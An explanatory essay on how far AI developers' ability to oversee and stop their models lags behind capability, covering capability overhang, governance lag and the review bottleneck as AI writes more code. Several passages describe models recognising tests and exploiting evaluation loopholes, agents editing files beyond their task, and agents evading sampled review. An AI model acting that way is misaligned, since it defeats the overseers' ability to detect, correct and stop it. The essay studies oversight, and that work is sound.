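# Governance capacity of AI developers relative to the capabilities they hold

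## What does it mean to hold a capability without being able to govern it?

An AI developer's governance capacity is its ability to oversee the AI systems it controls and put them to good use. It depends on whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to act. A developer's governance gap is the amount by which this capacity falls short of what its systems require at a given moment. According to *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint on who controls AI developers' decisions (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the leaders of the largest developers said publicly in September 2026 that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

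### Weights, agents and what it takes to hold a capability

An AI developer is a company or public body that trains advanced general-purpose AI models and controls their weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known developers in the United States, and Alibaba and Baidu are among the best known in China. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough specialised chips can run the model or retrain it to drop the refusals its developer built in.

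An AI agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. Software gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work through many steps towards a goal. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running. It starts on a schedule or a trigger, reads new information and acts. The agent stores the instruction but not the purpose behind it, so it keeps running after the person who set it up has moved to another job. They cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. A vendor of control tools paid for the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating its results as rough.

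A capability is anything an AI system can do when someone tries to get it to, even if no one has tried yet. Holding a capability means controlling the weights, computing power and access rights needed to use it. Most users of AI don't hold the capabilities they use. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all of which customers can reach only through an online service. If a hospital builds its triage system on one of these models, the developer can still change the terms or retire the model.

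A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide how much of the model's capability each outsider gets. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control over access. Everyone with suitable hardware then holds the capability, and the developer cannot recall it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that there is also no longer a company in which a supervisor could be embedded.

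The organisations that hold these capabilities are mostly private firms. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which attributes nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry. She contrasts this with the early internet, whose protocols came out of a publicly funded research system, so the state kept access to the foundations even after companies moved in. Governments lack such inside access to AI. Kim adds that the firms do not fully understand their models either, and that they work by enlarging a model, observing what emerges and adjusting. A developer can therefore hold capabilities that it has not discovered, which is one meaning of "capability overhang".

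### Oversight, deployment and control

Governance capacity has two parts. Oversight is the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the effects. Deployment capacity is the ability to turn a capability into safe and useful results. A developer might be good at oversight but poor at deployment, able to shut down any experiment within a minute but with no idea how to get its model working safely in a hospital. The corresponding term for governments is state capacity, the ability to carry out decisions through administration, revenue, expertise and law.

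The four acts of oversight come from Rikard Rosenbacke, an independent researcher in Sweden, and three co-authors at Lund University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. That is a reason for some caution about their remedies, but less about their definitions, which a reader can accept without buying any tool.

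Each act has different requirements. To detect a problem, someone needs information, which has become harder to get before a model's release. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often tell test settings apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous capability. To challenge a decision, someone has to object before it takes effect, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want that person's pay and promotion not to depend on the answer. Stopping means halting the training run, the release or the agent, not just recommending a halt or asking for a delay. A stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to do this. Reversal means undoing what has already happened, which is sometimes impossible, as with published weights, so all oversight of an irreversible decision has to happen before it takes effect.

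Rosenbacke and colleagues also separate technical control, the practical ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires an identifiable person with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that the system should stop. Institutional control depends on technical control, because a decision to stop a system has no effect if nobody can carry it out, but technical control can exist without institutional control. Anthropic's published rules say its models must never resist shutdown, and Microsoft has drafted a similar rule. If the models follow these rules, people can shut them down, but it is still an open question who may do so and who is accountable for a failure to do so.

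### Building, checking and stopping

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an industry in which different groups hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. Companies build and decide, independent evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate, but only within their borders.

An invented example shows how a developer can hold a capability without being able to govern it. Northmere has 400 engineers and a test team of six. It trains a model that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. The test team needs eight weeks to review a model of this size but has three before the launch. In the second week, a tester notices that agents built on the model have been editing a log file they had no reason to touch. She tells the head of product, whose bonus depends on the launch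 date, and he asks her for more evidence.

Any engineer on shift could end the agents' run with one command, so Northmere has technical control. But its written policy gives the power to delay a launch to "leadership", the chief executive assumes that the head of product would pass on anything serious, and the board next meets in seven weeks. The launch goes ahead, and by the time the board hears about the log file, four water utilities have connected the agents to their own networks. Northmere can cut off the utilities' access in minutes, but it cannot undo the changes the agents have already made on those networks.

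Northmere needed the finding to reach someone who could act on it in time to make a difference. A larger test team would not have fixed the problem, because it would have sent a better memo to the same head of product. A board member with the power to block launches but no testers of her own would not have fixed it either, because she would have had no findings to act on.

A real case from 2026 shows a milder split. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and acts as a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its decisions. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to training data records, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment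 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic's stated reason, that the details could accelerate other developers, is plausible and may even be a safety reason. Still, Anthropic decided how far anyone else could check METR's work. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything.

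### Routes from the gap to catastrophe

A governance gap does no harm by itself. It becomes dangerous when a powerful capability meets an error, an attacker or a neglected defence and nobody is in a position to intervene. There are at least five ways this could happen:

- A developer's own agents cause serious damage in the course of a task, as OpenAI's agents did on a limited scale in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
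- An executive or employee with privileged access uses a model for private ends, and colleagues find out too late or lack the standing to object.
- A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, or a dangerous discovery made with them, and uses what it stole without the developer's safeguards.
- A government seizes a developer or compels it to cooperate, then uses the models against rivals or its own population before a court or legislature can restrain it.
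- A defence against some AI-enabled attack already exists, but the organisations at risk have not installed it when the attack comes.

In December 2026, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in current use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Newer "post-quantum" encryption, designed to withstand both conventional computers and future quantum ones, offers better protection. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to it, which is slow and expensive. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also raises the concern that thieves could steal any new code-breaking method from the laboratory that found it.

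This warning describes a possible route of attack, but nobody has yet demonstrated an attack that uses it. The same three bodies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to upgrade quickly.

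### How capable the strongest models are

By late November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard of AI models, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and OpenAI limited it to approved security customers. AI also did more of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. METR's central estimate, reported by Infobae, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October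 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that the use of AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, but a newsletter is a weak source for a claim of that size. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

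### The case that institutions will catch up

Many people find this less alarming, and history supports them. Firms and states routinely run technologies that they only partly understand. Bayer sold aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. Regulators also do not need to keep pace with inventors. Kim writes that when genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety before release, all without building rival research programmes. Before the Federal Reserve, New York's banks policed one another through a shared clearing house, which inspected members that were the subject of rumours and could expel any that did not pass. Legislation came later. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty such mechanisms and observe that societies built them, saw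 them fail and rebuilt them to address the failure.

Developers may also have more time to learn to govern their models than benchmark scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that the tasks AI can handle in real work are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's rising success rates, because an agent that completes 35 per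 cent of day-long tasks has improved a great deal since March but still fails at most of them.

Institutions also responded in 2026. The developers reported their encryption findings to the government, which issued guidance. By OpenAI's own count, its documented staff time on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack.

It is harder to say how much comfort to take from the historical record. A list of existing mechanisms favours cases in which someone eventually built one, and it contains little about how much damage came first. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that every item on their list dealt with something slower than frontier AI, within one country, and with harms that people could mostly undo. Kim thinks the logic of crop regulation carries over to AI, but under harder conditions, because nobody knows what the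 technology is becoming. Kim's objection seems weaker than the one about reversibility, since governments can set terms of use without knowing how a technology will develop.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while rules made after conclusive data may come too late to prevent the harm. The optimistic case depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. Bank runs and contaminated crops mostly have been, but a theft of model weights might not be, because the thief keeps the copy.

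## What are capability overhang and governance lag?

A capability overhang is an existing capability that people have not discovered or do not use. A governance lag is the time between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of working institutions to govern it. Either can occur without the other. Most office workers ignore most of what their spreadsheet program can do, but this overhang does not create a need for a new regulator. A lag without an overhang would occur if customers used all of a new model's capabilities from the first day, years before any law covered it.

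### Spare hardware and undiscovered abilities

"Overhang" originally referred to computing hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, describes how this could happen. In its scenario, computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove extremely hard to work out. By the time researchers find them, cheap machines are plentiful. AIs could soon be running on all of them, outnumbering people and perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster, and control could pass suddenly from people to machines. AI Impacts contrasts this with a world in which the software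 comes while the hardware is still expensive. That would presumably leave more time to adjust, because each additional system would cost a lot to run.

Even this older sense is loose. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. In another discussion there, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a contributor suggests distinguishing an overhang before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do) from one after it. The first kind concerns whether someone could find the decisive algorithm while developers still had room to enlarge their training runs quickly. In either case, governments would get little warning, because nobody would have to build a visible new data centre first.

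By March 2023 the term was being applied to models rather than machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in *Import AI 321* (Clark, 2023) that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 that week. It did much better than earlier models on hard tests, could take in images, and could handle far longer texts. Clark argued that these changes together allowed more uses than anyone had tried, so neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what they were releasing, and users would discover it collectively over the following months and years. He added that nobody knew the full range of possible misuses either.

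Clark offered no measurement, and it is hard to see how he could have, because undiscovered abilities cannot be counted. Some of the abilities users later find also depend on tools and instructions they add, so it is debatable whether those abilities were in the model all along. But a developer that accepts even a weak version of Clark's claim cannot treat its pre-release test results as a complete list of the model's abilities.

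### Unused abilities and OpenAI's figures

In January 2026 OpenAI began applying the term "capability overhang" to abilities that are already known and on sale. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI estimated it by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working out an answer. Harder questions usually need more of them.

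Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs 20 dollars a month, a power user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times the typical subscriber's use. Among the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries used three times as much per person as the lagging ones.

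These figures are weaker evidence of an overhang than they appear to be. They compare some customers with others, but compare neither group with what the models can do, which is why OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. Almost any product would have a large gap between its heaviest and its typical users, and that gap doesn't show how much the typical user ought to use it.

Token counts also measure effort rather than results. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the company for equating the use of reasoning with productivity. OpenAI supports the link with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But enthusiastic workers might well both use more of these features and report saving more time. A more direct sign of unused ability is that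 19 per cent of active paying users of the business version had never used data analysis, 14 per cent had never used reasoning and 12 per cent had never used search, though some of them may have had no need to.

Another weakness is that the ranking of countries may mostly reflect who subscribes. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. But a 20-dollar subscription takes a much larger share of income there, so subscribers are likely to be unusually committed users, as OpenAI acknowledges in its note on methods.

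OpenAI has a commercial interest in this sense of overhang. Its *AI for human agency* equates seven times the "thinking power" with seven times the computing power, and access to computing power is a large part of what the company sells. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, spoke of "seven times the amount of intelligence" in a piece that Fortune (2026) quoted. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) presented the sevenfold and threefold figures alongside new offers to governments in education, health and cybersecurity. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the OpenAI programme that makes those offers. OpenAI also built its economic advice to the European Union around the idea. As heise online notes, heavier use would primarily benefit OpenAI, and the company's report does not address this. The numbers may still be accurate, but a company that earns money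 from heavy use has a reason to describe light use as a national problem, and the data do not show that light use is a national problem.

The different senses of overhang affect governance differently. Spare hardware could let a capability spread before institutions have time to respond. With undiscovered abilities, the lag begins before anyone knows there is something to govern. Unused abilities give institutions some slack, since an ability that few people use does less harm overall, but a successful campaign to increase use would remove that slack. Average use is also a poor guide to misuse, because one attacker who pushes a model to its limits can do a great deal of damage.

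### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn introduced the idea that institutions trail technology, which he called "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture, such as machines, factories and goods, from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adapt to it. He argued that in modern societies material culture usually changes first and the adaptation follows years or decades later. He thought adaptation could in principle come first, but only with a great deal of planning, prediction and control.

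Ogburn's most detailed case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's negligence. Ogburn thought this tolerable when tools were simple and accidents rare. By 1870, however, about 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, transport and trade, and he estimated that some 3,500 a year were dying in accidents. He concluded that the need for laws giving injured workers automatic compensation arose sometime between 1850 and 1870. The country adopted them around 1915, a lag of about half a century.

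Germany had adopted a compensation plan in 1884, so the idea was already available. Ogburn attributed the delay to other obstacles. Only some people suffered the injuries, but society as a whole had to change the law, and many state legislatures met only every two years. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a profile of his work, also explains why he thought the pressure increases. Inventors combine existing inventions to make new ones, so the number of possible inventions tends to grow exponentially with the stock, while society seldom adjusts to them instantly.

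Ogburn explained why institutions are late, and in 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why being early is also difficult. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument. While a technology is young, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people know so little early on because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

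Collingridge still thought control was possible, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite his dilemma and engage much less with the rest of his work. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that people can correct after a mistake, and limiting how much damage an error does. Many small units are easier to change than a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Advanced AI looks much more like the large units because it has a handful of developers and enormous data centres, so his advice is harder to follow there than in most industries.

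*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gave the modern version of governance lag its usual name, the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant argued that technology was speeding up while the law was, if anything, slowing down, as legislatures deadlocked and agencies took longer to make rules. As a result, some technologies fell under outdated rules and others had no meaningful oversight.

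In his introduction to the book, Andrew Askland argues that people cannot give up on keeping the law up to date with technology, because judges, legislators and regulators all apply principles to facts, and they apply them badly when they misunderstand the facts. His example of the gap is privacy rules that regulators write for a technology as it exists at one moment, and that no longer fit once companies change their practices. In the foreword, Peter French predicts that the lag will grow exponentially if people allow it to increase. He gives no measurements to support this, but the pacing problem can get worse even if the lag never grows.

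### How a constant lag produces a growing gap

A lag is an amount of time, whereas a gap is a difference in level. A capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a lag of T months.

A common measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI cites METR's 2025 finding that the length of task AI could do was doubling roughly every seven months. It adds that the best models could reliably complete tasks of about one minute in 2022 and of more than 30 minutes by January 2026. That is about five doublings, which would take just under three years at METR's rate, so the figures are roughly consistent. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, both put the doubling time lower, at about four months.

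The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. At a four-month doubling time, those 24 months contain six doublings, so the length of task that models could handle would have grown 64 times. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
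|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times | 4 times |
| 48 months | 4,096 times | 116 times | 16 times |

Suppose that legislators write rules for models that can handle one-hour tasks, and the rules take effect two years later. At the four-month rate, models can by then handle 64-hour tasks. The legislators immediately write new rules for 64-hour tasks, but these also take two years to take effect, and by then models can handle 4,096-hour tasks. The lag was two years both times, but the shortfall grew from 63 hours to 4,032. If the models had improved by the same number of hours each year instead of doubling, the shortfall would have stayed the same.

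The ratio between what models can do and what the rules assume stays at 64 in this example. A shorter doubling time raises the ratio even if legislators work as fast as before. With a 24-month delay, cutting the doubling time from seven months to four raises the ratio from 11 to 64. To keep it at 11, legislators would have to cut their delay to about 14 months.

The choice of 24 months is open to challenge. It counts from the Act's entry into force to the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, but general-purpose models existed before the Act. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives 41 months. Ending the count in August 2025, when the Act's duties on model providers began to apply, would shorten the lag by a year, though the Commission could not yet enforce those duties. Even the start of enforcement powers does not prove that a working institution exists, because that depends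 on how the Commission uses them. Ogburn had the same difficulty deciding when his lags began and ended.

### What the multiple leaves out

An agent that works for 64 hours produces more for a reviewer to read than one that works for an hour, but the same rule about who may switch it off can apply to both. The models of August 2026 therefore did not necessarily need 64 times as much governing as those of August 2024.

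Whether a constant lag widens the gap depends on how the need for oversight grows with capability. If the need grows in proportion to task length, institutions fall further behind every year. If each doubling of task length adds a fixed amount of oversight work, the lag keeps them six doublings' worth of work behind. The need probably grows in jumps. A model may need few controls until it is just capable enough to break into a company's network, and then need a whole new set. Nobody has measured how the need grows, so the growth in task length during the lag is better evidence of how outdated a rule's assumptions have become than of how much danger follows.

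The multiple also extends the trend beyond what the tests can measure. In May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had, so a 64-hour horizon is an extrapolation and the 4,096-hour figure is only an illustration. Time horizons are also a poor measure of other capabilities that matter to regulators, such as persuasion.

### How much governance is enough?

A governance lag ends once adequate institutions are in place, but nobody has defined "adequate" for advanced AI, so it is always possible for critics of the industry to claim that the lag is large and for developers to claim that it has ended.

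Critics raised the same objection to Ogburn's theory of "cultural lag", attacking it as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the theory fared. The study argues that the idea survived because it looked like objective measurement, which let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial. Ogburn himself had recognized some of the difficulty, writing that adaptation has no ideal end point and that a proposed reform does not prove a lag.

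Ogburn's accident case holds up better than most because he wrote after compensation laws had spread, so he could compare conditions before and after the change and count the people the old law had failed. In one New York investigation of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the injured received nothing, not even medical expenses. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for advanced AI, because no law governing it has a similar record of success.

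This objection shows that the whole governance gap can't be expressed as one number. It is much weaker against narrower claims, such as the claim that the test team at Northmere, the invented company described earlier, was five weeks short of the time it needed to review its model. Outsiders can check whether an organisation meets its own standard without first agreeing on what ideal governance would look like, though a developer can set itself an easy standard.

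Another objection is that early rules may be wrong and hard to withdraw. In a 2024 passage reproduced on the programmer Willison's weblog, Clark says that governments will have at least as much power in the future as people give them today, and guarantees that nobody will be able to take it back. Clark has an interest in the matter as a co-founder of Anthropic, and his guarantee is too strong. Missouri repealed its 1919 workers' compensation law by referendum, and courts struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York as unconstitutional. Still, a new agency with staff and a budget may well be harder to remove than a statute that employers dislike.

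Clark also supports the more modest step of having governments monitor AI's effects on society and measure how its capabilities progress. This fits Collingridge's advice fairly well, because monitoring reduces the early ignorance that leads to bad rules, and a government can change what it measures more easily than it can rewrite a law.

Waiting can also be useful because people learn more about a technology as they use it. The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe rests partly on this. But delay helps only if someone studies the problem in the meantime and acts on what they learn. American states could have studied the German compensation plan from 1884, yet none had a general law in force before 1910. Assuming constant accident rates, Ogburn estimated that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. Compensation laws would have prevented only some of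 those deaths, mainly by giving employers a reason to make work safer. Still, it is hard to name anything the states learned in the last 25 years of waiting that justified those preventable deaths.

With AI, some of what regulators learn also goes out of date while they wait. By the time a two-year study of how a model fails is published, few people may still use that model. Lessons about developers, such as whether a tester's warning reaches someone who can stop a launch, are likely to stay useful for longer.

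## Why does building outrun checking inside an AI developer?

An AI developer can build faster by buying chips and running more copies of its models, but checking still depends largely on experienced people, who are scarce and slow to train. Much of the checking also has to wait until a model exists, because nobody can predict all its abilities from the plans. A developer that pauses building to let checking catch up may lose customers and its technical lead to rivals that keep building.

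### Abilities that appear after training

As the earlier cases of undiscovered abilities showed, developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear power, where regulators can examine operators on well-understood principles. It quotes other researchers who call a model's behaviour an "emergent property", meaning that no designer wrote it into the code and nobody can yet read it there. Unlike a training run, testing has no natural end point.

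People who study safety also get slower feedback than people who improve capabilities. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone improving a model's coding can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. But safety researchers cannot safely give a model real power to see whether it would misbehave. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over.

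Opening the model to more inspectors may not help much. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares advanced AI with COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, so forced disclosure would let any competent statistician check it. With advanced AI, models can recognise tests, and even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve that problem. Rost's comparison of six governance arrangements is one person's judgement. The most capable systems in the comparison also tended to have weak institutions, so it cannot show whether capability or weak institutions caused the trouble.

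### Copying agents and hiring reviewers

A developer with spare chips can start another thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, but it may need months to find and train one more person who understands its code well enough to review it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines. But reviewers have to read those lines, so the figure may be a fairer measure of how much their work has grown. The company says human code review has become a bottleneck.

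AI may also reduce the supply of future reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who did not. Learning one library is much narrower than a whole career, but people usually learn to review code by first writing a lot of it.

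In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents take 1,000 actions a day that need review, and its 20 reviewers clear 40 each, or 800 in total. The backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 6,000 after 30 days. An action that joins the queue at that point waits seven and a half days for review, by which time any damage may be hard to undo. Five more reviewers would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it. If the developer then doubled its agents, the backlog would grow by 1,000 a day.

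Having reviewers read faster is cheaper than hiring more of them. A reviewer who does 40 reviews in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the 20 reviewers cut this to 9.6 minutes, each can do 50 a day and the backlog stops growing. A chart of the backlog would not show that each action now gets a fifth less review time.

The developer could also check a random sample instead of reviewing everything. If its agents now take 16,000 actions a day, the original 20 reviewers can still read 800 of them, or 5 per cent. Suppose a problem is spread over ten actions, none of them alarming on its own. Each action has a 95 per cent chance of going unread, so the reviewers have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of reading at least one of the ten.

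A reviewer who reads one of the ten actions may not recognise the problem it is part of. If the chance of recognising it is only one in five, the chance of catching the problem drops to 1 − 0.99^10, just under 10 per cent. Real reviewers could do better by concentrating on risky actions, but they would do worse if the agents could predict which actions the reviewers would read.

Random checks are much better at detecting a widespread weakness than a single hidden problem. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If a quarter of a developer's work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The developer would have to delay any release that depends on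 failed work until the team could explain that work. The proposal has not yet been tested in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues want to start with a pilot without binding penalties.

### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are code changes that developers submit for approval and then merge into the shared code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

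By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their level in early 2025. Some of that rise came from other changes at the company, and the main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

The number of people reviewing code did not keep up. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company's review process changed a great deal as a result:

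| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers reversed merged changes at about the same rate as before, and the share of pull requests they merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent. This could mean that many changes had never needed review and the company lost little by stopping, or that quality was declining slowly. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval becomes more lenient, and counts of reversed changes miss security holes that nobody has found yet. He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some harm to it.

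This evidence comes from one company, which sold customer-support software and had unusually good conditions for using AI. It is a reason to ask what an AI developer's output figures might leave out, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI review their code in the same way.

Open-source AI projects offer somewhat closer evidence because their records are public. Bodkin and colleagues examined 224 organisations and found that regular contributors' median code output rose 183 per cent between early 2024 and mid-2026. About 80 per cent of changes with no detectable AI use still got a formal human review, but human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, for changes with and without AI. Among changes from accounts that submit in bulk, the share with any human review fell below 30 per cent. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, but such a rapid improvement everywhere seems unlikely.

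*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source development, found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without any explicit review. That is less review than Bodkin and colleagues found, so the amount probably depends heavily on which projects are studied.

### Decisions handed over in small steps

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away to AI "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it from people. A team might first let an agent suggest code, then write it, run it, merge small changes without asking, and start other agents. Because each step saves time and the previous one usually went well, the team can stop understanding its own work without anyone deciding that it should.

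Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote that automatic reviews did much of the checking at the company and people stepped in only for exceptions. He said the company was moving towards having Claude start most of the agents itself. Bodkin and colleagues, who report this, also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. OpenAI says its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

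Small steps also weaken the final review before a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, people have already chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. A reviewer who disagrees with one of those choices may have to ask for a new training run, which is much harder to get than a different choice would have been at the start.

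Anthropic publishes an index of AI's share of its own research and development. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. On this scale, which comes from Epoch AI, an AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

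Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put Claude's lead share at under 1 per cent in February and noted that the company's own models had made the ratings. A model could easily overrate or underrate the human contribution, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Rating errors alone are less likely to explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report had already found that a staff survey on the use of its models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

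The index also does not measure oversight. A person still approves the work that Claude leads, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require that person to understand the work. Anthropic's other figures have the same weakness. Its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier, and the company treats this as evidence that the code works. That may be right, but the rate would also fall if busy engineers stopped looking closely.

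### What it costs to slow down alone

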